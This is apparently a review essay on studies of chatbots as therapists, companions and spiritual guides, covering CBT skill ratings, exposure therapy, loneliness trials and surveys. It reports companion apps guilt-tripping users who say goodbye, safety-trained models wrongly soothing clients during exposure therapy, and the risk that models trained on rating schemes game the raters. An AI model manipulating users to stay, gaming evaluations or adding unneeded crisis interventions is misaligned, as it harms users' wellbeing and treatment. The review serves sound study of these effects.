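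*Exploring the therapeutic competencies of large language models*, a study by Arthur Bran Herbener and colleagues at Aarhus University in Denmark, reached a less favourable result with a different chatbot. They recruited 65 students, all young adults with mild to moderate problems such as worry, perfectionism or nerves about giving presentations. Dolan (2026) reports in *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* that each student spent 30 minutes with the chatbot. A second model tracked the time and the conversation, and prompted the chatbot to move on from getting acquainted to working out the problem, trying a technique and wrapping up. Trained graduate students rated the transcripts.

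The chatbot reached 40 points in only 30 of the 65 sessions. Its adjusted average was 38.1, compared with 40.3 for human therapists in earlier studies using the same scale. It did better than the humans on general skills such as communicating empathy, but worse on skills specific to CBT. It struggled to identify students' key beliefs, help them work things out for themselves, and fit the technique to the person. Herbener told Dolan that the team was surprised by how much the chatbot's skill varied between sessions.

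The chatbot's standing relative to human therapists depends on which earlier studies it is compared with. Across all of them, it was 0.30 standard deviations behind. It was 0.08 behind in comparison with the six best-conducted studies, a gap easily explained by chance, and 0.52 ahead in comparison with five of middling quality. The overall deficit must therefore come from the remaining studies, presumably the weakest, where raters may have been generous to the therapists. But the Aarhus raters knew they were rating a chatbot, and Herbener points out that the human therapists' clients may have had different or more severe problems.

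Weak technique may be easier to fix than it sounds. Huang, Chbeir and colleagues (2026), in *TherapyGym*, trained a small language model in conversations with simulated patients. An AI judge rewarded it for CBT skills and penalised it for unsafe behaviour, such as failing to address a crisis. On a scale from 0 to 1, human experts rated the model's skills at 0.15 before training and 0.57 afterwards, and the rate of safety violations they found fell from 0.38 to 0.20. The usual pass mark of 40 out of 66 would be 0.61 on the skills scale, so training improved the model's CBT from poor to nearly adequate, at least on the nine skills that counted.

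Training a model on the marking scheme also makes the marks less informative, because the model may learn what raters look for without becoming more helpful. The patients in TherapyGym were simulated by software, so the study couldn't show whether the extra skill would help real people.

### Empathy on paper

AI compares even better with human therapists on single replies than on whole sessions. *Mind Companion* (Kamber, Brogna and colleagues, 2026) used real sessions of acceptance and commitment therapy, which teaches people to make room for painful feelings while acting on what matters to them. Eleven psychotherapists rated the therapists' replies from these sessions and the replies GPT-5.2 wrote in their place. They preferred GPT-5.2 for understanding, interpersonal effectiveness, collaboration and fit with the therapy. *Comparing Human and AI Therapists in Behavioral Activation for Depression*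 (Napiwotzki, Laue and colleagues, 2025) made a similar comparison with therapists in training, and experts rated the AI at least as highly as the trainees.

A reply that works in a session can look poor on its own. A therapist who has known a client for months might say only "and then?", which could be exactly right, but someone who read only that reply would rate it poorly. Kamber and colleagues limit their claim to the verbal content of isolated responses.

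Psychiatric interviews test a different skill, which is gathering information. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MentalHospital*, built simulated patients from 1,193 anonymised psychiatric records. Language models and 22 clinicians (eight psychiatrists and psychologists, and 14 medical trainees) interviewed these patients, ordered tests, wrote notes, and proposed a diagnosis and treatment. The researchers checked the answers against the original records, and AI evaluators trained to match specialists' judgement rated the work from 1 to 5.

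| Interviewer | Expressed empathy (1–5) | Interviewing skill (1–5) | Patient information uncovered | Score for naming the disorder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 1.22 | 4.25 | 82% | 83% |
| Medical trainees | 1.63 | 3.86 | 78% | 73% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.50 | 3.63 | 69% | 50% |
| QwQ-32B | 2.13 | 3.72 | 30% | 26% |
| MedGemma-4B | 2.16 | 2.57 | 26% | 3% |

MedGemma-4B, a small medical model, expressed the most empathy but hardly ever named the right disorder. The human experts expressed the least empathy and were best at everything else in the table. One of the researchers' examples helps explain this. A simulated patient mentions feeling anxious and sometimes hearing strange sounds. GPT-5.5 responds with a question about whether the sounds are like someone whispering in the patient's ear or come from outside, which a psychiatrist would need to know to assess a possible hallucination.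 Another model, Qwen3-14B, responds that this sounds frightening and that the patient doesn't have to face it alone, and invites the patient to say more. GPT-5.5 uncovered 90% of the relevant information in this case and scored 1 out of 5 for empathy, while Qwen3-14B uncovered 7.5% and scored 4.

The experts' score of 1.22 probably makes psychiatrists look colder than they are. They had no reason to comfort a computer program, and the score covers only their words, so this result is weak evidence that a frightened person would feel better understood by a model. The clinicians' lead in interviewing skill is more convincing, because they had every reason to ask good questions. GPT-5.5 found 85% of the information about the complaint that had brought the patient in, but only 56% of that about the patient's mental state, such as mood, perception and train of thought. A counsellor also needs to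 notice these to recognise a client who is too ill for counselling.

Averaged over five measures of accuracy, the experts scored 87% and GPT-5.5 scored 52%. The largest gap was in ordering tests, where the experts scored 92% and GPT-5.5 scored 23%. That measure counts matches with the tests in the records, so the experts may have scored higher simply because they shared the habits of the hospitals the records came from. Without that measure, the experts' lead falls from 36 percentage points to about 28.

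The evaluators also rated the rigour of QwQ-32B's diagnostic reasoning at 3.14 and that of the human experts at only 2.54, although the experts were far better at naming the disorder. Language models write out their reasoning at length, while a busy psychiatrist may write only a conclusion and a line of support. Any study that marks people and models on what they write, including Limbic's, could therefore underrate the people's reasoning.

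### Staying with someone's distress

A kind reply can be the wrong one in exposure therapy. In prolonged exposure, a treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder, the client describes the traumatic memory aloud and in detail while the therapist keeps them from avoiding it. The client learns that the distress is bearable. If the therapist soothes them, they may instead learn that they needed rescuing.

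*AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (Suhas, Sherrill and colleagues, 2026) tested four language models on 250 moments from simulated sessions of this kind. In one, a client is reliving a car crash, frozen in the road with headlights coming towards them, and has rated their distress at 8. Under the treatment protocol, the reply should only ask for another rating, which checks on the client without ending the exercise. Qwen 3.5 told the client that they were safe in the room and asked them to take a slow breath. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite did much the same and added that the client could contact a crisis line.

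In 175 of the 250 scenarios, the client's mental state seemed to be getting worse but there was no immediate danger. Three AI judges scored the replies in these scenarios from 0 to 1.

| Model | Acknowledged the distress | Appropriate as therapy | Followed the protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.36 |
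| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.90 | 0.48 | 0.23 |

A satisfaction survey or an empathy rating would probably reflect only the first of these scores, on which the models are almost perfect. Suhas and colleagues blame safety training, which teaches models to calm people down and mention sources of help. Between 34% and 42% of the replies from Sonnet, Qwen and Gemini contained the words "you are safe". In 49 cases, Gemini treated a memory as a current emergency. For example, it advised a client recalling a hostage situation to follow the instructions of the authorities on the scene.

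This may partly explain why chatbots have done so little for anxiety in trials, since few of those trials included exposure. But no patient took part in this study and no human therapist answered the same scenarios, so it can't show that the replies would do harm or that therapists would do better. The judges also disagreed about what counted as appropriate. One gave an average score of 0.52 and another 0.90. The models appeared to do worst when the client was at imminent risk of suicide or self-harm, but only six scenarios involved such a risk.

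The same caution could be right outside a clinic. Someone who describes a terrible memory to ChatGPT at midnight has no therapist, no plan for the exercise and nobody to call if it goes badly, so advice to breathe slowly and call a crisis line may be good. Unlike a therapist, a model may have to guess which situation it is in. Sonnet's much better scores suggest that models can learn to tell the difference, at least when the earlier conversation makes the setting clear. It inserted crisis resources where they didn't belong in only two of the 274 cases that the judges flagged.

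### What a label does to a reply

In most of these comparisons, the raters didn't know whether they were reading responses from a human or an AI, whereas chatbot users usually know they are talking to an AI. Herbener considers it an open question whether warmth from a machine has the same effect as warmth from a person, even when the words are the same.

Experiments suggest that knowing whether a reply came from an AI or a person changes how people judge it. *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder*, the Swedish trial mentioned earlier, summarises several of them. Without labels, clinicians and laypeople often do little better than chance at telling AI replies from human ones, and sometimes prefer the AI's. Lopes and colleagues (2023) showed laypeople unlabelled advice on common mental health worries, and they found ChatGPT's answers no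 less authentic, professional or practical than those from people. When Jain, Pareek and Carlbring (2024) revealed who had written each answer, ratings of the human answers went up, while ratings of the AI's hardly changed.

In that experiment, people gave the human extra credit rather than marking the AI down, which doesn't suggest a prejudice against machines. They may have valued a person taking the trouble to reply. If so, a company can't remove the gap just by making people more comfortable with AI.

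These experiments measured what people thought of a reply, not whether it helped them. Belief can also have a large effect on treatment. In an earlier experiment, researchers gave the antidepressant escitalopram to patients with social anxiety but told some of them that it was a placebo with side effects. Those patients were less than a third as likely to respond as patients who knew what they were taking. Belief might have an even larger effect on how much a conversation helps.

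### Telling patients the truth, or the opposite

In the Swedish trial, Jón Ingi Hlynsson, Gerhard Andersson and Per Carlbring recruited 263 adults with social anxiety disorder for a nine-week online CBT course, which included exercises in facing feared situations. Four of the six groups received written feedback on their homework about once a week. Two of these groups got it from 13 human therapists, most of them psychology students at the end of their training, and the other two got it from OpenAI's models. The researchers told one group in each pair the truth about the source and the other group the opposite. A fifth group took the course without feedback, and a sixth was put on a waiting list.

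This design separates the effect of the feedback's content from the effect of believing that an AI wrote it, whereas ordinary comparisons mix the two. If the content of AI feedback makes it worse, people who receive it should do worse whatever the researchers have told them. If the belief is the problem, people who think they have AI feedback should do worse even when a human wrote it.

Before anyone joined a group, 349 applicants rated how credible the treatment would be with human feedback and with AI feedback. The average rating was 35.0 for human feedback and 30.0 for AI, a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations. About 74% found the human version more credible, and 14% the AI version.

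The main outcome was a social anxiety score from 0 to 68, which averaged about 40 at the start. After nine weeks, people with AI feedback scored 1.15 points higher (slightly worse) than people with human feedback, with an uncertainty range from 3.62 points better to 5.91 points worse. The researchers had set 3.32 points worse as the limit for non-inferiority. Because the range extends past that limit, the trial did not establish that AI feedback was non-inferior.

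The range is wide partly because the trial stopped early, with 263 participants out of a planned 480. Only 96 of the 176 people who received feedback completed the final questionnaire. Among those 96, human feedback was ahead by 3.12 points, though dropouts could have distorted that figure. Given their data, the researchers put a 79% probability on a difference too small to matter, 17% on AI being meaningfully worse and 4% on AI being meaningfully better. The two are most likely about equal, but if there is a meaningful difference, it probably favours humans.

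Telling participants that their feedback came from an AI rather than a human had no detectable effect. Those told it came from an AI ended up 0.73 points better off, give or take about 5 points. They also rated their alliance with the writer about as highly as the other group did, so their low expectations of AI seem to have done them no harm.

But many participants didn't believe what they had been told. At the end, they rated who they thought had written their feedback, from 0 (certainly an AI) to 100 (certainly a human).

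| Who wrote the feedback | Participants told "human" | Participants told "AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Human therapist | 58 | 30 |
| AI | 35 | 22 |

Only people who received human feedback and were told so leaned towards believing that a human wrote it, and they leaned only slightly. Most people who received AI feedback but were told it came from a human suspected an AI. All the participants had agreed in advance that the researchers might mislead them, which probably made them more suspicious. The trial therefore compared people who suspected AI more with people who suspected it less, and a client who is sure they are talking to a person could respond differently from either group.

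After the treatment, the researchers offered to reveal the true source of the feedback, and only about 20% of participants wanted to know. Some of the others had received no feedback, so they had nothing to find out. The figure is still very low for people who had spent nine weeks describing the situations they feared most to a stranger or a machine.

A licensed psychologist read every AI message before it went out and never changed one, so participants got the AI's own words. But the psychologist would have caught a dangerous message, and with 88 people receiving AI feedback once a week, a failure that happens once in several thousand messages could easily not have occurred during the trial. A service that kept the psychologist would still have to pay for the time spent on review. Therapists usually spend about 20 minutes per patient each week on this kind of feedback, and reading a draft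 presumably takes much less time than writing one.

The other, more serious limit is that people who received feedback, whoever wrote it, did no better than people who took the course alone. They ended up 0.96 points worse off, with a range from 4.69 points better to 6.60 points worse. The course itself worked very well, with the treated groups finishing 13.64 points below the waiting list, an effect size of 1.23. But if weekly comments add little to a good course, AI and human comments will produce similar results, whatever their quality.

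Only 20 of the 44 people in the self-help group answered the final questionnaire, so the trial may have missed a modest benefit from feedback. The researchers do not conclude that human support is unnecessary. Their recruitment notices mentioned AI, which may have put off the people most opposed to it. They registered the trial only in April 2026, as it was finishing. Carlbring has received fees from OpenAI in the past three years.

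Feedback on homework is also a small part of what counsellors do. The Swedish therapists never spoke to their patients or had to respond while someone was crying, so the trial is poor evidence about replacing counsellors who see patients in person, though it is good evidence about replacing people who comment on workbooks.

### Human counsellors in disguise

*AI Versus Human-Delivered Online Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Anxiety Symptoms*, the trial with peer counsellors, used a simpler deception. All the participants in treatment thought they were talking to an AI, but half of them were talking to a human peer counsellor. Any advantage for the humans would therefore have to come from what they wrote, because participants didn't know they were human. As the last section described, neither group did significantly better than no treatment in the main analysis.

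To hide which sessions were human, the researchers trained the counsellors to write like an AI, which may also have made the comparison less reliable. Some participants found the counsellors' replies mechanical, and a journal reviewer objected that the training held back qualities that distinguish a human counsellor, such as flexibility and personal responsiveness. Another reviewer, Cordos, in *Review Reports*, wanted the researchers to present the AI's lack of empathy as something participants perceived rather than a fixed limit of the technology. That seems fair, because the chatbot ran on ChatGPT-3.5, which was already out of date when the researchers submitted the paper.

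The sample also had problems. The researchers picked the 90 participants from a larger project, using criteria they hadn't registered beforehand, and now call the study exploratory. They had tested the disguise on only six people, in a pilot. In the first draft, participants rated the therapy as more beneficial with the counsellors than with the AI, although they thought both were machines. If that result held up in a better trial, it would suggest that people can respond to something in human replies without knowing it's there. The Swedish participants had some of the same sensitivity, since they rated real human feedback as more human whatever the researchers had told them.

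### Preferences before and after use

Some people would choose a human even if the results were the same. Alex Imas, the economist who expects human service to become more valuable, tested one source of that value with Mandel by measuring how much more people would pay for an art print when it was exclusive. Exclusivity added 44% to the value of human work and 21% to the value of work made with AI.

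A likely reason is that people don't quite believe an AI print can be exclusive, since the machine could make another in a minute. The percentages measure only how much exclusivity adds, not how much more people pay for human art in the first place. They also don't carry over easily to therapy. A counsellor's hour is exclusive because nobody else can have it, while a chatbot may be holding a million other conversations. But clients who value the hour probably care that somebody has set it aside for them, and don't need other people to be turned away, as a collector might.

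At the start of the Swedish trial, 49% of participants said they would prefer feedback from a human for themselves, 13% preferred an AI and 37% had no preference. That is a fairly weak preference for humans compared with the 74% of applicants who found human feedback more credible. It seems some people expected a human to be better at the job but didn't mind which they got. The participants had volunteered for a study that mentioned AI, so the preference for humans is probably stronger in the general population.

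Some people may prefer a human because they expect to get better faster, and nine weeks of useful feedback from an AI could change their minds. Others, such as a grieving client, may want a human regardless of the results. The credibility questionnaire measured expectations about results, and the trial gives some reason to think that those expectations were too pessimistic about AI. It provides much less evidence about people who want a human regardless, because those who felt strongly could have chosen not to take part.

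A few findings suggest that people's preference for humans weakens as they use AI. In the Kai trial, more of the chatbot's users than of the students in group therapy wanted to continue, and Limbic's participants rated AI and human therapists about equally after talking to them. But neither group was choosing between a chatbot and a counsellor they already knew and trusted. The buyers of computer games described earlier paid no more for human work even before they had got used to AI, but the games were made by strangers, so this is weak evidence about attachment.

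The Swedish researchers could have learned more from their participants by repeating the question about preferences after nine weeks and attaching a price to each kind of feedback. The answers would have shown how many of the 49% still wanted a human and how much they would have paid for one.

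## Studies of companion chatbot users over weeks and months

Therapy chatbots are meant to reduce symptoms, but people mostly use companion chatbots for company. Researchers therefore ask whether users become less lonely, and whether they see more or less of other people. A chatbot might meet the need for company, or it might just fill the evening, as television does. Either could improve someone's mood, so a single conversation can't show which is happening.

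### Relief after each conversation

People feel less lonely straight after talking to a companion chatbot. For *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues had people rate their loneliness before and after a daily conversation for a week. The average rating fell by about 7.6 points, from 36.6 before the conversation. This was more relief than participants had expected.

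De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, adds that the relief was about as great as from talking to a human stranger, and greater than from watching YouTube or writing a journal. It seemed to come from feeling heard. But the relief didn't accumulate from one day to the next. Loneliness gradually fell over the week, but it fell in the control group too. The researchers suggest this may be because a daily check-in from a study can itself feel caring.

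### Trials lasting two to four weeks

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. By the end, participants were very slightly less lonely and spent slightly less time with other people. All nine groups used the chatbot, so the researchers couldn't rule out holidays or the season as the cause of these changes.

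The groups differed little. For the same amount of use, people who talked with a chatbot in either voice ended up a bit less lonely than people who typed, though this advantage faded among those who talked longest. People given personal topics, such as what they were most grateful for, ended up a bit lonelier than people who chose their own.

In a month-long study by Fang and colleagues, participants who talked to ChatGPT for longer each day finished lonelier, saw less of other people and depended on the chatbot more. The coefficients were small (0.03 for loneliness, −0.05 for socialising and 0.10 for dependence). Participants talked for an average of 5.3 minutes a day, with a maximum of 28, and chose for themselves how long to talk. The researchers adjusted for how lonely each person was at the start, but a bad month might have led someone both to talk to ChatGPT more and to see less of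 their friends.

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, came closer to testing whether a chatbot does more than pass the time. They assigned 183 American adults to either chat with Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. The 155 who finished did their assigned activity on more than six days a week.

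At the end of the trial, Replika users were no less lonely than the people who played Wordle. The groups also didn't differ on a social health questionnaire, which asked about belonging and satisfaction with one's social life. A trial of this size could have missed a modest effect in either direction.

The Replika group did report a stronger wish for company, support and someone to talk to after one week (1.95 against 1.46 on a scale from 1 to 5) and after two weeks, but not after three. Perhaps chatting with Replika makes people want more conversation without satisfying that desire. That could be good if it leads them to talk to their friends. The difference could also be due to chance, since Guingrich and Graziano compared the groups on several measures at several times.

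Participants who saw Replika as more humanlike were more likely to say it had helped their relationships with family and friends, but their social health scores were no better than other users'. They may have sincerely reported a benefit that other measures don't show, much as students in the Kai trial liked a group therapy that didn't reduce their anxiety.

Ruo-Ning Li, Elizabeth Dunn and colleagues at the University of British Columbia randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily activities for two weeks (UBC News, *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, 2026). Some texted another first-year student they didn't know, some texted "Sam", a chatbot designed to be an ideal supportive friend, and the rest wrote one sentence in a journal.

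Loneliness fell by about 9% among students who texted a peer, and by about 2% among those who texted a chatbot called Sam or kept a journal, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Students sent eight to ten messages a day to either partner, so the number of messages doesn't explain the difference. Empathy doesn't explain it either, because Sam's messages expressed more of it than the peers' did. Sam improved students' moods more than the journal did, but loneliness fell by about the same amount in both groups.

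Some of the peers' advantage may have come from outside the conversation. *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness than talking to an AI chatbot* (Petrova, 2026) notes that the paired students had briefly met in the laboratory, and that a fellow student can invite you to a study group. A third of the paired students exchanged contact details at the end. De Freitas also points out that Sam may not have remembered earlier conversations. The students weren't very lonely to begin with, so the result may not hold for someone who has nobody.

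The advantages a human peer has outside the conversation matter to whether chatbots could replace bartenders, because a bar also brings customers together. No trial has compared a chatbot with a bar, but if meeting other customers is what reduces loneliness, a chatbot that listens better than the bartender would still not provide the more useful part of the evening.

A much larger British experiment gives little reason to expect that a warmer chatbot than Sam would have done better. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, assigned 2,028 adults to five versions of the same language model. They had found a pattern in the model's internal activity that accompanies relationship-seeking behaviour. Adding this pattern while the model wrote made it joke, confide and claim feelings, and subtracting it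 made the model cold and formal. Participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

Warmth made no detectable difference to a combined measure of depression, anxiety and general well-being. The estimated effect was 0.00 standard deviations, with an uncertainty range from 0.05 worse to 0.05 better. For a combined measure of loneliness and social contacts, the estimate was 0.04, with a range from −0.02 to 0.10. Both ranges exclude even a small effect (0.2), so this is much stronger evidence of no benefit than the Replika trial. But everyone talked to some version of the chatbot, so this evidence concerns only the benefit of warmth.

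Kirk and colleagues also randomly assigned people to discuss either their feelings or British public policy. Those who discussed their feelings ended up with very slightly worse emotional health, by 0.06 standard deviations.

### Following users for a year

Trials lasting a few weeks can't show whether people gradually drop their friends. To look for slower changes, researchers have surveyed the same people more than once, without controlling how they used chatbots.

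Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn surveyed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over 12 months for *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026). Hedrih (2026) reports in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* that 2,149 people answered at least one survey and 979 answered all four. In each survey, 26% to 30% of respondents had used chatbots socially, which included asking for advice on life decisions.

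People who felt more emotionally isolated in one survey tended to use chatbots more four months later, and people who increased their use tended to feel more isolated in the next survey. Folk told 404 Media that both effects were small and similar in size. He cautioned against calling this a spiral, because something else in people's lives could be changing both their isolation and their chatbot use.

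Folk and Dunn found that breakups, house moves and new babies weren't followed by more chatbot use, so those events probably don't explain the pattern. An episode of depression still could. The result also depends on the measure of loneliness. With a single question about emotional isolation, loneliness predicted chatbot use and chatbot use predicted loneliness. With a broader measure of social connection, people with less connection still turned to chatbots, but using chatbots didn't predict a loss of connection. Folk and Dunn describe their analysis as exploratory and urge caution.

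Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, studied people who had already chosen a companion chatbot. They surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. By then, 108 of the 439 had stopped using chatbots. The researchers measured how intensively people used chatbots, how much they used them for companionship, and how much they confided in them.

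They tested a model of social displacement with two links. People who use chatbots more should spend less time with others in person, and people who spend less time with others should have lower well-being. Multiplying the two links gives the part of the association between chatbots and well-being that runs through time with people. For intensity of use, the first link was −0.17 and the second was about 0.14, so

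−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02.

These numbers are in standard deviations. A user who was one standard deviation above average in intensity would be 0.02 standard deviations lower in well-being by this route. That is roughly 0.03 points on the study's seven-point scale, which is too small for anyone to notice in their own life.

| Aspect of chatbot use | Link with time spent with people | Link with well-being through that time | Remaining link with well-being |
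|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity | −0.17 | −0.02 | −0.06 |
| Companionship | −0.14 | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| Confiding | −0.15 | −0.02 | −0.05 |

Going by Zhang and colleagues' estimates, spending less time with people accounts for roughly a quarter to a third of the small association between heavier use and lower well-being. They write that it is the main explanation. That part of the association is statistically significant and the rest isn't, but the rest is more than twice as large.

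The study also can't establish what caused what, because it compares chatbot use, time with people and well-being in the same follow-up survey. Suppose someone lost their job two months before the survey. They no longer see their colleagues, they feel worse, and they have more time for Character.AI. Their answers would fit the displacement model, even though the chatbot hadn't reduced their time with people. The researchers adjusted for well-being a year earlier, but that doesn't account for a job lost since then.

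Zhang and colleagues also didn't ask in the first survey how much time people spent with others, so the data can't show whether that time fell. People who were using chatbots more at the first survey didn't have significantly lower well-being a year later, once the researchers accounted for their use at follow-up. To test whether timing mattered, the researchers simulated use at points between the surveys by taking weighted averages of people's two answers. The association with lower well-being never changed sign, but it weakened as the earlier answer got more weight. Recent use may matter more than earlier use, but the same pattern would appear if low well-being led people to use chatbots more.

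About 63% of the original users didn't take the second survey, mostly because they had left the survey platform. The heaviest users and those with higher well-being were less likely to return, which makes the raw averages misleading. Average life satisfaction fell from 4.99 in the first survey to 4.41 in the second, but part of that drop must come from the change in who answered. The researchers corrected statistically for dropouts, but this can only adjust for differences they were able to model.

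### Why the relief doesn't last

The short and long studies conflict less than they seem to. Ratings taken straight after a conversation show clear relief, trials lasting a few weeks mostly show no lasting change, and the year-long surveys show slightly worse outcomes among people who use chatbots more. One person's experience could fit all of these findings. For example, someone's loneliness score might be 37 every evening, fall to 29 after a chat, and return to 37 the next day. They would get relief 365 times a year, but an annual survey would find no change in their loneliness.

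The year-long surveys could show worse outcomes even if the chatbots do no harm. Folk and Dunn found that lonely people are more likely to take up chatbots, so users will on average be lonelier than non-users. Repeated surveys reduce this problem because researchers can account for how people were doing before, but these surveys miss changes that happen between them.

The amount of use also differs. Ten minutes a day for 21 days is three and a half hours, which is hardly enough to displace a friendship. The Character.AI users typically reported about half an hour a day, and half of them had been on the app for more than a year when the study began. If chatbots displace friendships only at that level of use, the trials would have missed it.

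A chatbot's appeal also wears off. In the first session of Kirk and colleagues' study, people found the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 0–100 scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Over the weeks, people also felt less understood by the chatbot, but sadder when conversations ended. At the end of the study, 44% chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot.

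Over the month, 23% of participants came to like the chatbot less but feel sadder about parting from it, which Kirk and colleagues regard as an early sign of dependency. For every 11 people, about one more showed this pattern when discussing emotional topics with a warm chatbot than when discussing political topics with a cold one. Many people with the colder versions showed it too, and feeling a little sad on the last day of a study is much less serious than addiction.

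Chatbots may also fail to provide something that people need from company. In Fortune (2026), the psychologist Nicholas Epley says that talking to a chatbot doesn't give people the sense of being known by another person. This can be consistent with De Freitas's finding that people felt heard, since someone can feel heard for ten minutes without feeling known. Sahandi and Banks found a similar split in *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026), a survey of 467 people who used AI socially. They sorted these users into five groups, from those who treated AI as a tool to those who felt an intimate bond with it. The closer groups felt far more cared for and connected in their relationship with the AI, but general loneliness differed only slightly between groups.

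Li thinks the peers did better because people need to give support as well as receive it. In her trial, students responded with much less empathy to Sam than to a fellow student, who might also be worried about exams. Her explanation is plausible, but the trial didn't test it separately from the chance of making a real friend, which could also explain the peers' advantage. One of the main attractions of chatbots is that people can confide in them without burdening friends, but some of those friends might have been glad to help and felt closer for it.

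### Apps that don't want users to leave

De Freitas argues that some companies already make their chatbots seem to need the user, and that people then stay partly to look after the chatbot.

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested how six widely used companion apps reply when a user says goodbye. The apps were PolyBuzz, Character.AI, Talkie, Chai, Replika and Flourish. GPT-4o played the user, exchanging four pairs of messages with a chatbot before saying goodbye. The researchers ran 1,200 of these conversations and classified the chatbot's reply to each goodbye.

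In 37% of cases, the reply used one of six manipulative tactics. Some replies made the user feel guilty for leaving so soon, and some hinted at a secret or a selfie the user would miss. In others, the character grabbed the user's wrist. Five of the six apps produced such replies. The sixth, Flourish, is a wellness app made by a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose alongside profit. The other five earn more from advertising, subscriptions or paid extras when people stay longer.

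This doesn't prove that the companies wrote the tactics on purpose. A model trained on romantic fiction may act like a clingy partner without being instructed to, and a company may then keep that behavior because users stay. The 37% applies only to conversations in which the user says goodbye. Users did so in 23% of a set of real conversations from Cleverbot and 12% of a set from Flourish. At those rates, manipulative replies would appear in about 4% to 9% of all conversations. But people said goodbye in more than half of the longest conversations, so the most involved users would see such replies much more often.

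The tactics keep people chatting, at least for a few more messages. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, manipulative replies increased engagement after a goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed because they were curious or angry, and enjoyment had little effect. The same replies made them more inclined to quit the app and criticise it to others, so a company that uses these tactics may lose customers despite the longer conversations. Most participants were new to the chatbot they used. De Freitas predicts that attached users would find it harder to leave, and that feeling responsible for a chatbot would divert care from other people, but nobody has yet tested either prediction.

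### Who benefits

Chatbots are most likely to benefit people who want to feel better right away and have nobody to talk to. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn compares them to potato chips, which are worth eating if you're starving and have nothing else but are a poor replacement for meals. The comparison depends on better company being available. Dunn says it is not yet known whether chatbots help severely lonely people, and UBC News quotes her suggestion that isolated elderly people might gain more from them than students do.

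The evidence on lonely users is mixed. In the Kai trial, anxiety fell most among the loneliest students. But Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports that people with few social ties who sought emotional support from AI companions had lower well-being. The Kai trial assigned the chatbot at random, whereas the Stanford users had chosen their own companions, perhaps because they were already struggling. The Kai trial is therefore better evidence of what a chatbot can do for a lonely person, but the Stanford study may better reflect how lonely people fare with apps they choose themselves.

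A chatbot's purpose may also matter. De Freitas cites a six-week study in which college students with a wellness companion became less lonely than students without the app, and felt more connected to their university. Comparing the app with no app is a lenient test, but the gain in connection to other people is encouraging. He also cites a survey in which 3% of Replika users said the app had helped to prevent their suicide. If even a few of them were right, that benefit would outweigh a great many slightly lonelier evenings, yet it would barely change an average loneliness score.

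People who use chatbots for practical advice may be at risk, not only those who use them for romance. *Frictionless Love* (Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) analysed 8,207 interactions with AI companions that people had described on Reddit. Accounts of romantic partners often mentioned strong attachment, but signs of disruption to daily life and offline relationships were more common in accounts of AI coaches (25%) and guardians (19%). People who post on Reddit aren't typical users, and the researchers inferred these signs from the posts. The finding is still plausible, because someone who consults an AI coach about every decision may have less reason to ask a friend.

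Chatbots can also encourage people to talk to each other. The Association for Psychological Science describes another of Dunn's experiments, in which people thought of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Half prepared for it with AI, and the others used AI for something unrelated. Those who had prepared were more likely to have the conversation.

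## Chatbots as gurus and spiritual guides

Besides seeking company or relief from anxiety, some people ask chatbots what God wants, or whether their life has a special purpose. Cult leaders answer such questions, but they also win over doubters, command obedience and turn their followers into a group. Chatbots have done much better at some of these things than at others.

### Giving spiritual advice

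Many Americans would take spiritual advice from a chatbot. In a November 2025 survey of 1,514 adults by the research firm Barna, 30% agreed at least somewhat that such advice is as trustworthy as a pastor's, according to Christianity Daily's *American Christians say AI spiritual advice is as trustworthy*. The figure was 34% among practising Christians and 40% among millennials. Survey respondents tend to agree with the statements they are shown, so these figures may be too high, but practising Christians were no more hostile to the idea than non-Christians, 27% of whom agreed.

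One possible reason, according to Zheng (2026) in *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask*, is that religion gets people used to looking for moral guidance from clergy and other outside sources. *Research Suggests Thinking About God Makes People More Likely to Trust AI*, from Duke's Fuqua School of Business, describes experiments in which people relied more on AI recommendations after researchers prompted them to think about God. But those recommendations concerned things like financial products and dental treatment, and people can trust such advice without feeling any devotion to its source.

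Spiritual chatbots appeal to people for much the same reasons as chatbot confidants. In *Value-Sensitive AI for Prayer* (2026), one participant expected to pray more honestly with an AI because it was outside her social circle. But another thought that arguing with the AI could put it between the user and God, and a third worried that small shifts in what it wrote might lead to "cult-like influences".

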